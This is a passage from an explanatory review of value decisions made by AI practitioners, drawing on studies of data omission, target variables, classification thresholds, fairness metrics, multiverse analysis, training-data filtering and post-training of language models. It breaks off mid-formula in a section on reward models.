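# Value decisions made by AI engineers without ethics training

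## What is a value decision, and how is engineers' work studied?

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) model involves many choices, such as what the model should predict, which data it should learn from, what counts as a good answer and when it is fit to release. Many of these are value decisions, meaning that they favour some people's interests, or some goals, over others, whether or not the person choosing sees it that way. Practitioners make most value decisions. They are the people whose job is to build, test, manage or review AI systems, including engineers, data scientists, product managers and designers. Few practitioners are ethicists, people with formal training in ethics, usually a degree in philosophy or bioethics. Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed, surveyed and occasionally watched practitioners to find out how they make these decisions.

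One ordinary value decision arises when an engineer preparing a table of data about people notices that one ethnic group has few records. Any statistic for the group will be unreliable, so the engineer deletes the rows or merges them into a category labelled "other". *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments across 142 publications and found both practices to be common, often for convenience (comparing two groups is simpler than comparing six) and sometimes for privacy. All the publications were about fairness in machine learning, so the people dropping small groups were researchers trying to stop models from treating groups unequally. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), for example, used survey data from twelve western US states, including Alaska and Hawaii, and merged the smallest Hawaiian islander, Native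 American and Indian groups "to avoid minuscule group sizes".

Once the rows are deleted, the model learns nothing from those people and nobody can calculate how often it is wrong about them. Everyone else gets a cleaner analysis and a quicker project. But an engineer who keeps the rows may report a disparity that does not exist, because estimates of the gap between groups are especially prone to bias when a group is small, according to *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025). Regulators face the same choice. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rule lets an auditor leave out any category that is less than 2% of the data. American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3% of the US population and about 22% of Alaska's, so they may be close to the cut-off in one employer's pool of applicants and a fifth of another's.

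The harm done by leaving a group out of training data is hard to predict. In an experiment for *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), researchers retrained a face detector several times, each time leaving out the faces of one ethnic group. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces made little difference, even to the detection of those faces. Leaving out Black faces made the detector worse at finding them and increased the disparity between groups. An engineer cannot tell from a row count whether an omission will matter this much, and needs test data from the missing group to find out.

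### From the choice of problem to release

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, divides building a model into defining the problem, acquiring and curating data, developing and checking the model, and deploying it. Suppose a company wants software to rank job applicants. Past records don't directly measure whether someone is a good employee, so its engineers must first choose something the records do contain for the model to predict, such as a manager's rating or length of service. They then gather old applications. If the records lack the answer the model is supposed to learn, people supply it through annotation, the work of attaching labels, ratings or preferences to data.

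In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to shrink its errors on these examples, and the engineers choose the formula that measures error. They then test the model on examples they held back. They may also compute a fairness metric, a number that compares how the model treats different groups, such as the gap in their error rates. A model like this usually outputs a probability, so somebody has to set the classification threshold, the probability above which the system acts, for example by passing an application to a recruiter. Somebody also has to decide whether the test results are good enough. Some companies add a launch gate, a required check that can stop a release. Some have a route for escalation, passing a concern or a disputed decision to someone with more authority.

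After a chatbot or other language model has learned from a large body of text, it goes through post-training, in which examples and rewards shape how it answers. The reward is a score for each response, which makes similar responses more or less likely. Whoever decides what earns a high score therefore decides a good deal about how the model behaves.

Ratti explains why this work involves values even though little of it looks like ethics to the person doing it. The qualities that engineers aim for are vague, so somebody has to specify them. A "representative" dataset, for example, may match the population on social, ethnic or technical factors, and each choice produces a different dataset. The qualities also conflict with each other. Medical records from a poorly served area make a dataset more representative, but they tend to have gaps, so an engineer who insists on complete records will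 end up with fewer patients from that area.

Even a program that reads handwritten digits depends on judgements like these. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) describes a classic 1989 system trained on handwritten zip codes from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The developers had to judge that this handwriting was typical enough for their purpose, and they noted that the system made errors on writing styles missing from the training set.

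### Inductive risk

The best-known argument that technical work cannot avoid values comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. In his example, we need far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had thought of the problem in that form.

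Philosophers call this chance of error inductive risk, a term that goes back to Carl Hempel. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from the final verdict to the steps before it, since a scientist can also go wrong in choosing a method, accepting a measurement as sound or interpreting the results. Her cases are animal studies of whether dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Researchers compare dosed animals with undosed ones and set a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference in cancer rates must be before they attribute it to the dose. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Reducing both errors requires a better test, such as one with more animals. Douglas observed that researchers mostly do not argue about the level but take it from the tradition of their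 field or from their statistics software.

Engineers run the same risk when they decide that a model's test score is good enough, as do people who draw conclusions from scores. Sterkenburg names the engineers' decision as a natural place to apply the argument. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out, with little success. If the low scores are misleading and lives are in fact fairly predictable, governments will miss more effective and consistent ways of helping. If officials trust predictions that do not work, they will misdirect public money and harm people who should have benefited.

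A scientist might hope to avoid value decisions by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do with it. Jeffrey (1956) developed this position in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. In one of his examples, a person thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If skating would be as good for them as a soaking would be bad, they should try the ice, but the same odds could be a reason to stay ashore if a fall meant drowning. In another example, a scientist accepts outright that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey, and no single standard of proof is right for both. A probability is useful to both because each can combine it with what is at stake.

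Rudner had anticipated this argument. He replied that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the scientist must still decide how sure to be before accepting that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He acknowledged "great difficulties" with his own view, ranked Rudner's point among the most serious, and granted that those difficulties might be fatal.

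Douglas's reply was more practical and applies better to engineering. People treat what scientists tell them as authoritative, and they cannot weigh errors they never hear about. By the time a finding reaches them, someone has already chosen the method and sorted good data from bad. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agreed with critics of Rudner's reasoning but defended his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that they must make value judgements for deep-seated pragmatic reasons.

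The probability a hiring model supplies depends on which past employees counted as successes and which groups the engineers dropped, and the employer may know about neither. The model therefore only partly fits Jeffrey's recommendation, even when it leaves the threshold to the employer. If software acts on the score automatically, whoever set the threshold has decided in advance how it will treat every applicant.

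Philosophers disagree about how far the argument reaches. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) holds that values enter through design choices inside machine learning, as well as through the data and the uses of the output. Sterkenburg thinks some of the reasoning for this is too hasty. Data alone never settle which general pattern to infer from them, but it does not follow that the choice must rest on moral or social values. An engineer may choose a simple family of models because learning theory offers better guarantees of accuracy for it, or may build in what specialists know about the subject. Sterkenburg still concludes that building a real system brings in other considerations, such as the cost of computing. He also repeats a warning from another philosopher, Ward, that it is close to a tautology to call risky choices value-laden merely because they affect things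 people care about. The warning is fair, and it applies to a broad definition of value decisions, under which nearly every choice in building a model counts as one. Researchers using such a definition still have to find out how much a particular choice matters, to whom, and whether the engineer had a reason for it.

### Intentional, conventional and arbitrary choices

Rudner ended with a caution against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) provides terms for the ways this happens in machine learning. It discusses how engineers can often build many models that score about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. The developers' choices determine which of these models is used to assess a job applicant or a patient.

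In this scheme, a choice is intentional if the developer makes it deliberately and understands its effect, for example by adding a term to the training formula that penalises unequal treatment of groups. A conventional choice follows custom or convenience, without knowledge of the effect, as when a team uses a neural network because that is what people use, although a simpler model would do. An arbitrary choice is one whose effect on the finished model no one can predict. An example is the choice of random seed, a number that determines the outcome of the random steps in training. Engineers can learn what difference the seed made only by training several models and comparing them.

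A value decision is implicit if someone makes it by default, habit or convenience, without weighing the alternatives. Conventional choices that affect someone's interests are usually implicit. So are arbitrary ones, unless the team trains the alternative models and compares who fares better under each. Whether an intentional choice is implicit depends on what the developer considered. For example, an engineer who picks a simpler model so that people can understand it has weighed accuracy against clarity, but may never have asked which people the model will be less accurate for.

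Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that real choices seldom fall under one heading. In the case of the deleted ethnic group, concern about noisy statistics is a considered reason, but a cut-off of fifty or a hundred rows is more likely to be custom, and chance in how the data were assembled can put a group on either side of it. When many developers copy the same customary default, the same people can lose out in one system after another. Ganesh and colleagues built their scheme from published research and offer it as groundwork for ethnographic studies, so it classifies choices without showing how often engineers make each kind.

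### How researchers study practitioners

Implicit choices are hard to study because people cannot describe a decision they did not notice making. Some research methods handle this problem better than others, and researchers rely heavily on one that handles it badly. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of practitioners, dated from 2019 to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They included only studies that involved industry practitioners directly, through interviews, surveys or similar methods. This excluded papers that only tested an algorithm and studies that covered only public-sector developers or academics.

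Interviews appear in 106 of the 161 studies, with 27 participants on average. They are good at drawing out reasons, frustrations and the history of a project, but the accounts are given after the event, by people who agreed to talk about responsible AI and who may want to present themselves or their employer well. Repeating interviews with the same people helps with one weakness, because changes in what they report cannot come from a change of participants. Vaast, in a study that Deng and colleagues cite, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. Workshops, typically with about a dozen participants, appear in 26 studies, 18 of which also used interviews. They let researchers watch people reason through a problem together, though the researchers usually supply the problem.

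Surveys, used in 28 studies, reach more people, with about 200 respondents on average and around 1,000 in the largest. They can show how common an opinion is and how groups differ. But respondents can only answer the questions they are asked, and the results depend on who responds. One survey in the review, of more than 1,000 senior executives, is better evidence about company policy than about what engineers do on an ordinary day. Comparing surveys across years is also risky, because a later sample may contain different kinds of practitioner.

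Ethnographers spend long periods inside an organisation and see choices as people make them, including choices that no one would think to mention. An early field study by Passi and Jackson found that practitioners kept poor records of how they had built a model's inputs and chosen its measures of success, which later made the results hard to interpret. Studies since 2023 describe more systematic record-keeping. Fieldwork is slow, covers few teams, needs a company's permission and may change how the people being observed behave. It is also rare. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people during their normal work.

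To learn whether a course, a checklist or an ethicist's advice changes what engineers build, researchers need to compare engineers who received it with similar engineers who did not. Controlled experiments make this comparison, and the review found two such experiments. Their usual weakness is that a short task with invented stakes may reveal little about a real project with a deadline. Experiments on models, such as the one with the face detector, are easier to run, and they measure the consequences of a choice quite precisely, but they cannot show whether practitioners would make that choice or why.

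Only nine of the papers in the review included participants from Asia. Of the studies that reported gender and race, many noted that white, male and Western practitioners were over-represented. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that meet the review's criteria, so they know the field well but also have a stake in it. The largest gap is in research on the newest systems, since most of the studies deal with predictive models. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier AI labs, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They consider it unclear whether findings about expertise, documentation and accountability hold for the people who build large generative models.

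## Which value choices go into a predictive model?

A predictive model estimates something unknown about a person or an event from records of earlier cases. Before engineers can build one, somebody has to turn an aim into a quantity that the records contain. Researchers call this step problem formulation and the quantity the target variable. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people and might have its model predict the probability of a missed payment. Under that target, a borrower who pays late once and then repays everything counts as a failure.

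### The problem and the target variable

In some projects, the aim already determines who will lose. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes US universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A $20,000 scholarship could pay one poor student's full tuition. The same money, split four ways, could attract four wealthier students who pay the rest of their fees, bringing in an extra $240,000 over four years. A university that asked its data scientists to find the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would favour different applicants.

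An aim that nobody objects to can still lead to an unfair target. An employer who wants good sales staff may have a model predict sales figures because they are easy to measure. If past sales are higher in one group of employees than in another, the model will favour that group, even though a different target might have served the employer just as well. Records may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Policing models often predict arrests instead of crimes, and arrests are a racially biased record of crime. The engineers' tests will not reveal this problem, because the test data contain the same wrong labels as the training data.

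Passi and Barocas also observed a target variable change during a project. Between June and November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. Its subsidiary CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

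Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which they took to mean that the dealer could arrange a loan. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each borrower with the dealer most likely to approve one.

Matching borrowers with dealers required records of the dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them because they had little to gain. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence loan approval. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores from the credit bureaus without borrowers' consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of borrowers and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts then pointed out that, according to market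 research and word of mouth, borrowers with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The data scientist used this cutoff to sort most of the ranges into two classes, and the model's task became predicting whether a borrower's score was above 500.

It failed. Many borrowers fell between 476 and 525, and the best models separated them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team would have had to buy commercial data to find out whether it did. The project stopped two months later.

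The choice between these targets would have mattered to borrowers. With matching, almost everyone has some chance of reaching a dealer, but dealers keep getting the kind of customer they already accept, so any prejudice in their past decisions continues. With the 500 rule, a borrower below the line may never reach a dealer, even one who has lent to such people before, while a borrower above it may reach dealers who would not have considered them before. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer. They report that staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either, and made the changes because of missing data, cost and the difficulty of the prediction. The model never reached borrowers, so these effects are hypothetical, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

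*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) found data scientists still working in much the same way several years later. They made do with the data at hand and adjusted the target until it seemed close enough to what they wanted to measure. They weighed how well it captured the idea against how easy it was to predict, how simple it was and what resources it required. They often acknowledged that the result was imperfect, so people who choose a poor target may know that it is poor.

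### Requirements that nobody writes down

A government team in Brazil had a different difficulty. It was building a model to sort citizens' proposals by theme, but nobody had settled what the categories should be. The national participation platform had received more than 60,000 proposals, too many for officials to read and organise by hand. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the project's history from January 2025 to March 2026, using 43 documents and pieces of code, along with interviews with six participants.

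Several people worked on a draft list of themes before it was rejected as "not at all what I want". The team then adopted a vocabulary already in use across the federal administration. Participants disagreed about who had suggested it, and their reasons for accepting it included its availability, its coverage of every agency, its official standing and managers' familiarity with its terms. The categories matched managers' own reports, but the director of the body that requested the platform called the vocabulary "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". For simplicity, the team also limited the output to two themes per proposal, although a proposal could belong to three or four. As a result, when a citizen's proposal touches several policies, one of the responsible ministries may never see it.

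Ferreira and colleagues identified 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work. Only 38 (40%) were recorded as requirements or criteria in an issue or meeting note, and none of the 17 criteria for the project's success were. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined it. No interviewee discussed in any depth whether the model worked less well for some groups of citizens, but the interviewer did not ask, so this is weak evidence that the team ignored the question. The lead researcher was also an engineer on the team, so he had unusual access but was analysing decisions he had taken part in. The researchers interviewed no citizens who had submitted proposals.

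An earlier ethnography shows how an engineer can deal with a concern about users without regarding it as an ethical one. For *Capturing the Unobservable in AI Development*, Wu (2024) spent October to December 2023 with the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats. The lab was building a system to summarise conference sessions and answer questions about them. The system used language models, so it was not a predictive model of the kind described here, but its developers also had to define a vague task.

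They asked a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided answers into key points and supporting facts. The summaries took that form. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the same annual event for years, cared mainly about what was new, so the lab began working on comparisons with earlier years. Wu, a paid intern there, had attended a handful of conferences and wrote instructions for the system based on that experience.

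The lab's manager worried that the system could present a politician's personal view as a country's official position, because it retrieved passages without their context. A diplomat might then act on the error. The manager always described this as a performance problem, and the lab's response included a button that showed users the source passages. The episode suggests that interviewers who ask engineers about ethics will miss some of what engineers do to protect users. The Brazilian interviews from 2026 also suggest this, since the participants discussed citizens' interests mostly as questions of vocabulary and output format. Wu concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical, but three episodes from one lab cannot establish that, and the claim would make the word "ethical" nearly useless for telling decisions apart.

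### Data, groups and features

Once a team has a target, it decides whose records to keep. Fairness researchers often delete small ethnic groups, especially from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in one Florida county that researchers use to predict reoffending. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38 of 59 studies using COMPAS left out some racial groups. All but one of the remaining 21 studies merged groups, and 53 of the 59 reduced race to two categories. This disadvantages defendants in the smaller groups, because nobody measures their treatment separately.

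Some characteristics never enter the data. In their earlier review of fairness experiments, Simson and colleagues found that none of the 36 datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion, although anti-discrimination laws around the world protect them. Three datasets recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used that information to check for unfairness. Privacy law is part of the reason, since the European Union restricts the use of data about religion and health. The restriction protects people from misuse of the information but also makes it harder to find out whether a model discriminates against them.

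Engineers then choose the features, the pieces of information the model may use to make its prediction. The law sometimes requires them to leave out race or sex, but the model may still treat the groups differently if other features, such as a person's neighbourhood, are closely related to the one left out. Cost can also limit the choice. *Design Matters* (Arco and Loeckx, 2025) illustrates this with a case study of predicting which pupils will drop out of school. More varied data might make such a model more accurate but cost too much to collect. Pupils whose difficulties appear only in the missing data would then be less likely to get help.

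Many engineers let software pick a model's features using statistical tests. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found that two standard routines occasionally made models fairer, while a third consistently made them less fair. The three are alternatives in the same popular programming library, and an engineer couldn't tell from their names (SelectKBest, SelectPercentile and SelectFpr) that they affect fairness differently.

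### The threshold

Moving the classification threshold trades one kind of error for another. In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to choose patients for a further test. At one cutoff, the model misses 100 patients who have the disease and raises 900 false alarms. At a higher cutoff, it misses 300 patients who have the disease and raises 300 false alarms.

B makes 600 errors and A makes 1,000, so B is more accurate. But B also misses 200 more sick patients than A, while sending 600 fewer healthy ones for an unnecessary test. B is better only if a miss does less harm than three false alarms. A is clearly better if the disease is deadly and the test is a blood sample, but the hospital might reasonably choose B if the disease is mild and the test is risky.

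The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and take a patient whose probability of having the disease is p. Leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of p × M. Calling the patient in has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The hospital should call the patient in when the first figure is larger, and the right threshold, t, is the probability at which they are equal:

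t × M = (1 − t) × F, so M / F = (1 − t) / t.

Setting a threshold of t therefore treats a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.1 a miss is nine times as bad, and at 0.8 a quarter as bad. Most software defaults to 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. An engineer who leaves the default alone has made that judgement about inductive risk, probably without noticing. The formula also agrees with the example. Of the 800 patients between the two cutoffs, 200 have the disease, so their average probability is 0.25, and (1 − 0.25)/0.25 is 3.

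The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of patients given a probability of 0.2 have the disease, and so on for other values. A model may be calibrated overall but overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another. A single threshold then sends patients in the first group for testing at a lower actual risk than patients in the second. The rule also assumes that an error is equally harmful to everyone, although a day off work for a test is a bigger loss to someone without sick pay.

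Organisations often set the threshold by budget instead. If a clinic can test only 10% of its patients, it tests the 10% with the highest scores, and the threshold is the lowest score among them. The clinic can still use the formula to work out how little weight this threshold places on a missed case.

Unlike a classification threshold, CarCorp's cutoff of 500 was part of the target variable, so changing it would have meant training a new model. A classification threshold can be changed after training with a single line of code, possibly by someone who didn't build the model.

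### The fairness metric and the test set

A team that wants to check its model for unfairness has to choose which errors to compare. For example, a health agency might use a model to predict which people on low incomes lack public health insurance, and send them information about it. The agency would then fail to inform uncovered people whom the model wrongly marks as covered, and would send unneeded information to covered people whom it wrongly marks as uncovered.

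One common metric, the equalized odds difference, compares two rates across groups: the share of covered people whom the model correctly marks as covered, and the share of uncovered people whom it wrongly marks as covered. The analyst finds the largest gap between any two groups on each rate and reports the larger of the two. A score of 0 means that both rates are identical across groups. A score of 1 means that, among people with the same real status, the model marked everyone in one group as covered and no one in another.

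Another approach compares precision, the share of people marked as covered who really are. The two approaches can give different results, as another invented example shows. Groups X and Y have 1,000 people each, with 500 covered in X and 200 in Y. The model correctly marks 80% of covered people and wrongly marks 20% of uncovered people in both groups, so its equalized odds difference is 0. In X it marks 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so a "covered" mark is right 80% of the time. In Y it marks 160 correctly and 160 wrongly, so the mark is right half the time. Equalized odds gives uncovered people in both groups the same risk of being overlooked by the agency, while equal precision lets officials trust the mark equally for both groups. When groups differ in how many people are covered, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both standards in full.

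The score also depends on who is in the test set. A team may merge minorities into one group, leave out the groups it dropped from training, or test in a single city because data from there are easier to get. Each choice can save work or improve the published score, but it can also hide errors that affect the people left out or merged.

### What happens when researchers try every combination

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) examines how much such choices matter using multiverse analysis, a method psychologists developed after many published findings failed to replicate. An analyst lists the defensible options for each decision, runs the analysis with every combination and looks at the whole range of results.

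The task was to use US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine design decisions.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Features to leave out | None; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups to drop from training | None; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
| Scaling of numerical data | None; standard scale |
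| Age | Exact; ten-year bands; three equal-sized groups; four equal-sized groups |
| Income | Exact; $10,000 bands; three equal-sized groups; four equal-sized groups |
| Coding of ordered categories | A yes-or-no column for each; a single number |
| Type of model | Logistic regression; random forest; gradient boosting; elastic net |
| Split between training and test data | Random; balanced by insurance coverage; balanced by race; balanced by both |
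| Threshold | 0.5; mark the lowest-scoring 10% as uncovered; mark the lowest-scoring 25% as uncovered |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 combinations. The researchers trained a model for each and calculated its equalized odds difference by race, keeping every group in the test data.

The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, depending largely on the threshold, and was only weakly correlated with the fairness score (0.19). Many models performed about equally well but differed greatly in fairness, so a team that chose a model on performance alone would have left fairness largely to chance.

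Simson and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in fairness each decision explained. The way of splitting the data accounted for 37.5%, the threshold for 8.1%, and the combination of split and threshold for another 31.3%. No other decision or combination accounted for as much as 1%. Marking only the lowest-scoring 10% as uncovered produced the fairest models on average with three of the four ways of splitting the data, but the least fair when the split was balanced by insurance coverage, which an engineer could not have predicted by considering the threshold alone.

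The importance of the split is surprising, since most engineers regard it as routine. The metric may be part of the reason. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so only a few of its members can have been in any test set. If just one of them was covered, the group's rate of correct marks would be either 0% or 100%, and the largest gap between groups could jump. Each way of splitting the data puts different people in the test set, so some of the effect may be chance. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and found similar patterns, but chance would matter in every repetition. In their 2025 paper, they warn that taking the largest gap among many groups can overstate the differences.

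The 2024 study also evaluated each model in 28 ways, producing about 1.7 million scores. The researchers varied whether to compare all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else, whether to leave out of the test any groups dropped from training, and which part of the population to test on, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or US citizens only. For 94.5% of the models, scores for the same model differed by at least 0.9 between evaluations. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another.

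Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking". For example, a company could try several evaluations and publish the most flattering result. But a team could also get a flattering score honestly, by merging small groups because their statistics were unreliable. Merging may hide that a minority is badly served, but without it a group's score may depend on a few people. A regulator who sees only the final score can't tell whether the team was manipulating it, so the researchers recommend publishing the results of all the evaluations.

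### How real teams differ from the grid

The study shows that ordinary choices can greatly change a fairness score. It cannot show how much they do in practice, because it gives every combination equal weight, including some that no competent team would release. Real teams do not choose at random; they copy earlier projects, keep defaults and make related choices. A team worried about privacy, for example, might drop small groups and also put ages into bands. If nearly every team uses a threshold of 0.5, the threshold will explain little of the difference between real models, yet it will affect everyone those models assess.

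All 61,440 models predict the same target, the choice that occupied CarCorp for months, so the study provides no evidence on whether changing the target would have mattered more than changing the split or the threshold. Simson and colleagues examined a single task and do not claim that the same decisions will matter most elsewhere.

Three 2026 papers on multiverse analysis support a cautious reading. *Agentic Path Maps* notes that there is no single correct list of options, and that including poorly justified ones can hide meaningful effects. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* warns that rankings of decisions can be inaccurate when analysts derive them from a statistical model fitted to the results. According to *Making Uncertainty Visible*, the method is meant to find out which defensible choices change a conclusion. The 2024 study does this well for one dataset.

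The 2025 follow-up weighted the options by people's actual preferences instead of equally, though not by the preferences of engineers. On the same insurance task, 517 visitors to a music-themed science website chose among options for eight decisions, and the researchers calculated scores for all 784,896 combinations of model and evaluation. The second most popular choice of training data was data from white people only. The most popular model came close to the best available balance of performance and fairness. About half the participants who chose racial groups kept all of them. The most popular evaluation compared every group separately across the whole population, which few published studies of COMPAS do. Participants split almost evenly between comparing groups by precision and by the share of covered people correctly identified.

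## Which value choices shape how a language model behaves?

The makers of a language model influence its behaviour by choosing which text it learns from, which example answers it imitates, what earns a reward, which requests it should refuse and which test results can stop a release. They don't start by deciding what the model should predict, as CarCorp's staff spent months doing, because a language model learns to predict how a text continues.

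### Filtering the training text

Most training text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Engineers delete most of it with automatic filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a common filter for English keeps 28.2% of the text, one that removes repetitive pages keeps 45.3%, and the steps used to build DCLM-Baseline, an open training dataset, keep 2.1%. Those steps include removing duplicates and scoring pages for quality.

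Engineers often define quality by collecting writing they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books and news, and keeping the web pages that resemble it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a filter of this kind to US high school newspapers and compared the results with data about each school's area. The filter favoured writing from cities, larger schools, and places with better-educated residents and more expensive homes, although it had no information about where anyone lived.

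Other filters remove text that engineers consider bad. The engineers who built C4, a collection of web text, deleted every page containing any word on a blocklist that included "sex". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive words. Someone who doesn't get a suggestion only has to type a few more letters, but in C4 the same word could remove a whole page of sex education. The list also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language, a group of dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that more recent open datasets also often under-represent and misrepresent these dialects.

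*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared the C4 list with three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, against 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The figures for women and men were 61.4% and 47.3%. Another list, made up of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so the choice of list affects which group is flagged more often.

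Two linguistics students working as interns then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two people can't represent readers in general, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole web. The students' reasons also conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

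Filtering also has benefits. Earlier research that Stranisci and colleagues cite found that removing toxic text makes a model less likely to produce unsafe answers, though it lowers the model's test scores somewhat. Engineers have to decide how much to remove, and some publish the decision. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers scored documents in nine languages for toxicity and deleted the worst 5% in each. This treats languages equally in one sense, but if 2% of pages were hateful in one language and 8% in another, the filter would delete harmless pages in the first and leave hateful ones in the second. Outsiders can make this criticism only because the developers published the figure. *AboutMe* (2024) notes that developers' descriptions of their filtering are sometimes missing or too vague to reproduce.

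### Choosing the answers to imitate

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of examples matters. They trained the same models on two popular datasets, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

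Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of computer-generated tasks, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the model more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides. An engineer who picks WildChat because it sounds like natural conversation may therefore also give the new model OpenAI's caution about politics.

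Developers often follow this stage with preference training, which uses pairs of answers where someone has marked the better one. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely changed the model's stances much, because both answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. One exception was climate change, where two of the three training methods they tried raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and 0.27, both larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

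The training method can also magnify an imbalance in the examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used US survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. When 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the trained model typically gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions where it gave either group's answer. The effect was weaker when the model reasoned before answering.

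Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a preference that a model had already learned. More fine-tuning on evenly balanced examples worked, but balanced examples did little under direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers. The order of the training stages also mattered. When they used a large model to train a smaller one, the smaller model learned the preference even from material without opinion questions.

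These models were fairly small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown. But an engineer could easily choose between these methods based on speed or test scores without asking whose opinions each one amplifies. Giving two groups equal space is also a value decision. It may seem fair when the groups are about the same size, but otherwise it gives a small group as much influence as a large one.

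### Weighting the rewards

In a further stage, the model writes its own answers and a reward signal scores them. The score often comes from a reward model, which engineers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

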